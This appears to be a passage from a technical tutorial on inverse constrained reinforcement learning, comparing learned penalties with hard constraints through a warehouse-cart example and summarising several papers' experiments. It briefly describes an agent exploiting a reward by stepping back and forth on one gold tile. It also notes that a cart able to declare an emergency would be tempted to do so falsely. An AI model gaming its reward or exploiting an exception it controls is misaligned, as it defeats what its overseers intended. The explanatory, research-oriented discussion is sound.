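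The test can rule out a low penalty more easily than it can establish a limit. If the supervisors put a penalty of 20 points on the water and click on the wrong trip 12% of the time, they will choose the dry trip 88% of the time at all three savings, just as they would with a limit. The engineers would need to test a saving of about 20 points, which means a dry trip of 280 metres, to see the supervisors' choices change. If the cart can never save that much in this warehouse, it will behave the same way with a penalty of 20 as with a limit.

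Pooling the supervisors' answers can also mislead the engineers. Suppose half the supervisors assign the water a penalty of 4 and the other half follow a strict rule. Together they choose the dry trip 88%, 69% and 50% of the time. This pattern looks like a penalty of 6, which none of the supervisors holds, so the engineers should look at each supervisor's answers separately.

The engineers need to ask supervisors which trip was better overall. If they ask only which was safer, supervisors have no reason to consider the saving, so their answers won't show whether they would accept the water for a large enough saving. The engineers also need to show whole trips, because a six-second clip does not show how long the detour is. Watching 30 pairs at each of the three savings would take three hours at normal speed, but the engineers could speed up the dry parts or display each trip's length on the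 screen.

### Inferring limits from what people give up

Software can also infer limits from what people do. If drivers keep taking the detour when the shortcut would earn them more, something may be stopping them from using the shortcut. Researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow.

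Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They assume that people are more likely to take trajectories with higher returns, and never take one that breaks a constraint. If $C$ is the set of constraints, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ breaks no constraint in } C\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

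where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ allows. Adding a constraint removes some trajectories from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint therefore removes the trajectories that people would otherwise have been most likely to take, without removing any that they did take.

Suppose ten drivers all take the detour. With no constraint, each would take the shortcut with probability 0.88, so the probability that all ten take the detour is about six in ten billion. If a constraint forbids the wet stretch, the detour is the only route left, so the probability is 1.

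The software builds up the set of constraints in four steps:

1. Calculate what share of trajectories would contain each state, action or other feature under the current constraints.
2. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Repeat until another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

The stopping rule in the last step prevents overfitting. If the software could forbid any combination of states and actions, the most probable explanation would always be that everything not demonstrated is forbidden.

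Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found forbidden states, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The method can find only constraints that change behavior, and agents would hardly ever have made that move anyway because the goal was in the bottom right-hand corner.

In another experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle. The software had already learned a reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden. The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If one of the ten drivers had crossed the water, the software could not have inferred a ban on crossing it.

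The four-step search needs a list of separate states and actions, which a robot with continuous movements does not have. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed steps and near 0 for forbidden ones. The method first trains an agent to maximise the known reward while almost never taking forbidden steps. It then adjusts the network to raise $\zeta$ on the experts' steps and lower it on the agent's. The two stages alternate until the agent behaves like the experts. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the agent must obey a constraint while it trains, as *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) explains.

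In one of Anwar and colleagues' tests, an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a gold tile on a race track. An ordinary agent earned more by stepping back and forth on one tile than by going round the track. An agent with constraints learned from an expert that did laps went round as intended. The method also matched the experts on two simulated robots that were not allowed to go more than three units backwards. But a comparison method that added $\ln\zeta$ to the reward as a penalty did equally well in all these tests.

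### Why the same behaviour fits a reward or a constraint

Both methods assume that engineers already know the reward for the task, which the software uses to calculate how much the drivers gave up by taking the detour. Without that reward, the software could not distinguish avoiding the water from preferring a longer route.

Even when the task reward is known, a large penalty can look like a strict ban. If drivers assign a penalty of 12 to the water, the probability that all ten take the detour is 99.95%, compared with 100% under a ban. More demonstrations with the same saving would hardly help distinguish the two. Demonstrations from tasks where the shortcut saves different amounts would be more informative, as with comparisons.

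*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) assumes that engineers know only the range of possible task rewards, rather than the task reward itself. Its method learns a single overall reward from the demonstrations, then splits it into a part for the task and a part for the constraints.

### When learning a constraint reduces to learning a reward

Inferring a constraint usually involves three nested searches. The software looks for a cost function $c$, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and a policy $\pi$ that solve

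$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\left[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy and $J_{r-\lambda c}$ is the expected total of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. In other words, the software looks for a cost and a multiplier that make the experts' policy score as well as possible against its strongest rival.

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) noticed that the cost and the multiplier appear only as a product. A crossing with a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 4 has the same effect as one with a cost of 4 and a multiplier of 1. If the software can rescale the cost, it doesn't need to search for the multiplier. It only needs to find a correction to the known reward that explains the experts' behaviour, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

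Their theorem has two parts. First, the multiplier is unnecessary if the software can choose any non-negative multiple of each cost function available to it. A cost that can only be 0 or 1, like RLSF's, does not meet this condition. Second, any solution to the reward-learning problem also solves the constraint-learning problem if, in addition to the first condition, the rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with unrestricted weights, and the set of policies meets a technical condition.

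Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler approach on five simulated robot tasks, most of which limited how far the robot could go in one direction. They compared it with a method that uses a multiplier, training each method for five million steps with five runs per task. They summarised the results with four measures, including the mean and the median. The basic version broke the limits significantly less often than the multiplier method by three of the four measures. An improved version did too, and it earned significantly more reward before its first violation by all four.

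These results show that the multiplier can be removed without making learning worse, but removing it may not have caused the improvement, because the new method also trained its policies with a different algorithm (SAC instead of PPO). The researchers couldn't get the older method to work well with SAC. Results also varied a lot between runs. In another test on one robot, 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories broke the limit. Both methods almost never broke it, and the new one got significantly more reward only in the 20% case.

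The theorem is about how to learn the function, so engineers still have to decide whether to use it as a penalty in the reward or as a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues recommend reusing the learned function as a constraint on new tasks, with a new multiplier for each task.

### Transfer to a new task

A learned penalty only has to be large enough to explain the demonstrated behaviour, so it can fail when the task changes. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an unsafe path earns 2 points, a safe one earns 1, and the expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.5 explains this choice because it lowers the unsafe path's score to 0.5. But if the rewards change to 2.5 for the unsafe path and 0.5 for the safe one, the same penalty lowers the unsafe path's score only to 1, and the agent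 takes it. A learned ban on the unsafe state would still keep the agent off that path.

They also compared how much data the two approaches need. The upper bound for learning a constraint is larger by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The actual difference may be smaller, because both bounds are for the worst case.

Yue and colleagues compared the penalty method with a learned constraint in four grid worlds. New versions of the grids raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 point during learning to 2, 7, 7 or 15 points, and agents' random moves from 5% to 10% of the time. The penalty method learned faster in the original grids. In the new grids, its agents entered forbidden squares, while the average cost for agents with a learned constraint fell to zero and their reward approached the expert's. Because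 both the reward and the randomness changed, the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the failures.

Lindner and colleagues found the same problem in larger tests, where software learned from safe demonstrations of different tasks without being told the rewards. Their own method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as speed or time spent in certain places. It treats any mixture of these averages as safe and searches that set for the best policy. The mixtures stay within the true limits if, as the method assumes, those limits apply to averages and costs are weighted sums of the features.

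In ten-by-ten grid worlds, CoCoRL always found safe policies, while three methods based on learned rewards did not, although one of them knew the true reward for every demonstration. At the simulated road junction, agents with learned rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They broke many more rules on a new task, probably because the penalties were no longer the right size. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When it could not find a suitable policy within its safe set, it stopped the car before the junction and earned no reward.

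*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also argues that learned rewards need an explicit treatment of safety to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

These results are evidence against reusing a fixed penalty, but Hugessen and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem. Suppose software learns a cost of 4 for crossing the water, and on a new task the shortcut saves 6 points. If the engineers subtract 4 from the reward, the cart will cross. If they instead use the learned function as a cost with a threshold of 0, training will raise the multiplier above 1.5. A crossing will then lose more than 6 points, so the cart will take the detour. Yue and colleagues' grid-world experiment did not test reusing a learned function in this way.

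### Transfer to a new robot

Anwar and colleagues also applied the constraint they had learned with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to two new agents, with five runs for each. The first was a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle with a radius of ten units. Part of the circle was in the forbidden area, more than three units behind the starting point. The second was Ant with two legs disabled.

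With the learned limit, both robots performed about as well as experts. Agents trained with the constraints from the two comparison methods earned less reward than agents that ignored the limit, even though a violation ended the run. The comparison agents never broke the limit, so their learned constraints probably forbade too much. The experiment shows that a learned limit can carry over to a different body, but because the team enforced all three constraints as limits, it doesn't show that a penalty in the reward would have failed.

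The team had to relearn the limit for the simple robot using only Ant's position, because the two robots had different joints. A limit on position is also unusually easy to transfer, since it means the same thing for every robot body.

Other limits depend on how a robot moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning tends to forbid the failure itself and every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid it. For example, suppose the old cart needs two metres to stop. No careful driver would be heading for the water at full speed within two metres of it, so the software may learn to forbid that situation. A heavier cart that needs five metres to stop could obey the learned limit and still slide into the water. A lighter cart that can stop in less than two metres would slow down earlier than necessary.

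This is like mistaking an advantage function for a reward, because the learned function combines what people object to with what a particular robot can do. The paper suggests learning a separate constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. For the carts, only the water itself would eventually be forbidden, and each new cart would have to learn its own stopping distance.

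### Limits on the average and limits on every run

Suppose the managers allow 50 water crossings in a day of 200 trips. The shortcut saves 2 points on 150 trips and 6 points on the other 50. The best plan is to cross on the 50 trips with the larger saving. On any single trip, the cart appears to face a penalty of between 2 and 6 points for crossing, because it crosses when the shortcut saves 6 points but not when it saves 2.

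The two carts behave differently when the mix of trips changes. If the larger saving is available on 100 trips, a cart with a fixed penalty of 4 will cross 100 times. A cart that retrains with the average limit will still cross 50 times, because the multiplier rises until it matches the larger saving. If every trip saves only 2 points, the cart with the fixed penalty will never cross, while the cart with the average limit can still cross 50 times. If the limit instead applied to every run, with a threshold of 0, neither the mix of trips nor the size of the saving would matter.

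Lindner and colleagues prove that a penalty cannot always replace a limit on an average. Suppose the cart may cross on at most a quarter of its trips, and each crossing saves 2 points. Crossing on exactly a quarter of trips is optimal only if the penalty is exactly 2 points per crossing, but that penalty makes crossing on every trip optimal too. Hugessen and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result, because it guarantees only that some reward explains the experts' behaviour, not that every policy optimal for that reward is safe.

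Lindner and colleagues' paper also shows that a single penalty shared across tasks sometimes cannot explain the behavior in all of them. Suppose the drivers cross on a quarter of their trips in each of two tasks, and a crossing saves 2 points in the first and 6 in the second. The penalty would have to be exactly 2 to explain the first task and exactly 6 to explain the second, so no single penalty explains both.

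An average limit is also hard to detect by comparing single trips. A supervisor who is happy with 50 crossings a day may accept one when the saving is large and object when it is small, so the varying-saving test would suggest a penalty for each crossing rather than a limit. To check for a limit, the engineers could show her summaries of whole days with the same savings but different numbers of crossings, and ask which days are acceptable.

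### When a price is the better choice

Suppose a worker collapses and the cart is bringing a defibrillator. If the dry route takes a minute longer, almost everyone would want the cart to risk the water. Under a strict limit, it will still take the dry route, or wait if that route is blocked. With a penalty instead, the cart can cross when the delivery is worth enough. Even for an ordinary delivery with the dry route blocked, crossing earns 20 − 8 − 4 = 8 points and waiting earns nothing.

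A penalty also suits harms that are small and vary in size, such as wear on the tyres or a slightly bumpy ride for the boxes. Forbidding every bump would make little sense, and a threshold would treat a trip just above it very differently from one just below.

However, a penalty works as intended only if the rest of the reward is accurate. If the learned reward is 10 points too high somewhere on the far side of the water, a cart with a penalty of 4 for entering the water will drive through it to get there. A limit would still keep the cart out, so it is safer when the harm is serious and the engineers don't fully trust the reward. The penalty is also uncertain in an emergency, because the engineers can learn little from comparisons with savings of 2 to 6 points about what the supervisors would accept to save a life.

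The managers could instead keep the limit and add an exception, such as "do not drive on wet floor unless a first-aider has declared an emergency". They would have to decide who can declare one and what the cart may do until someone cancels it. The cart should not be able to trigger the exception, because it would then have an incentive to declare an emergency whenever the shortcut saved time.
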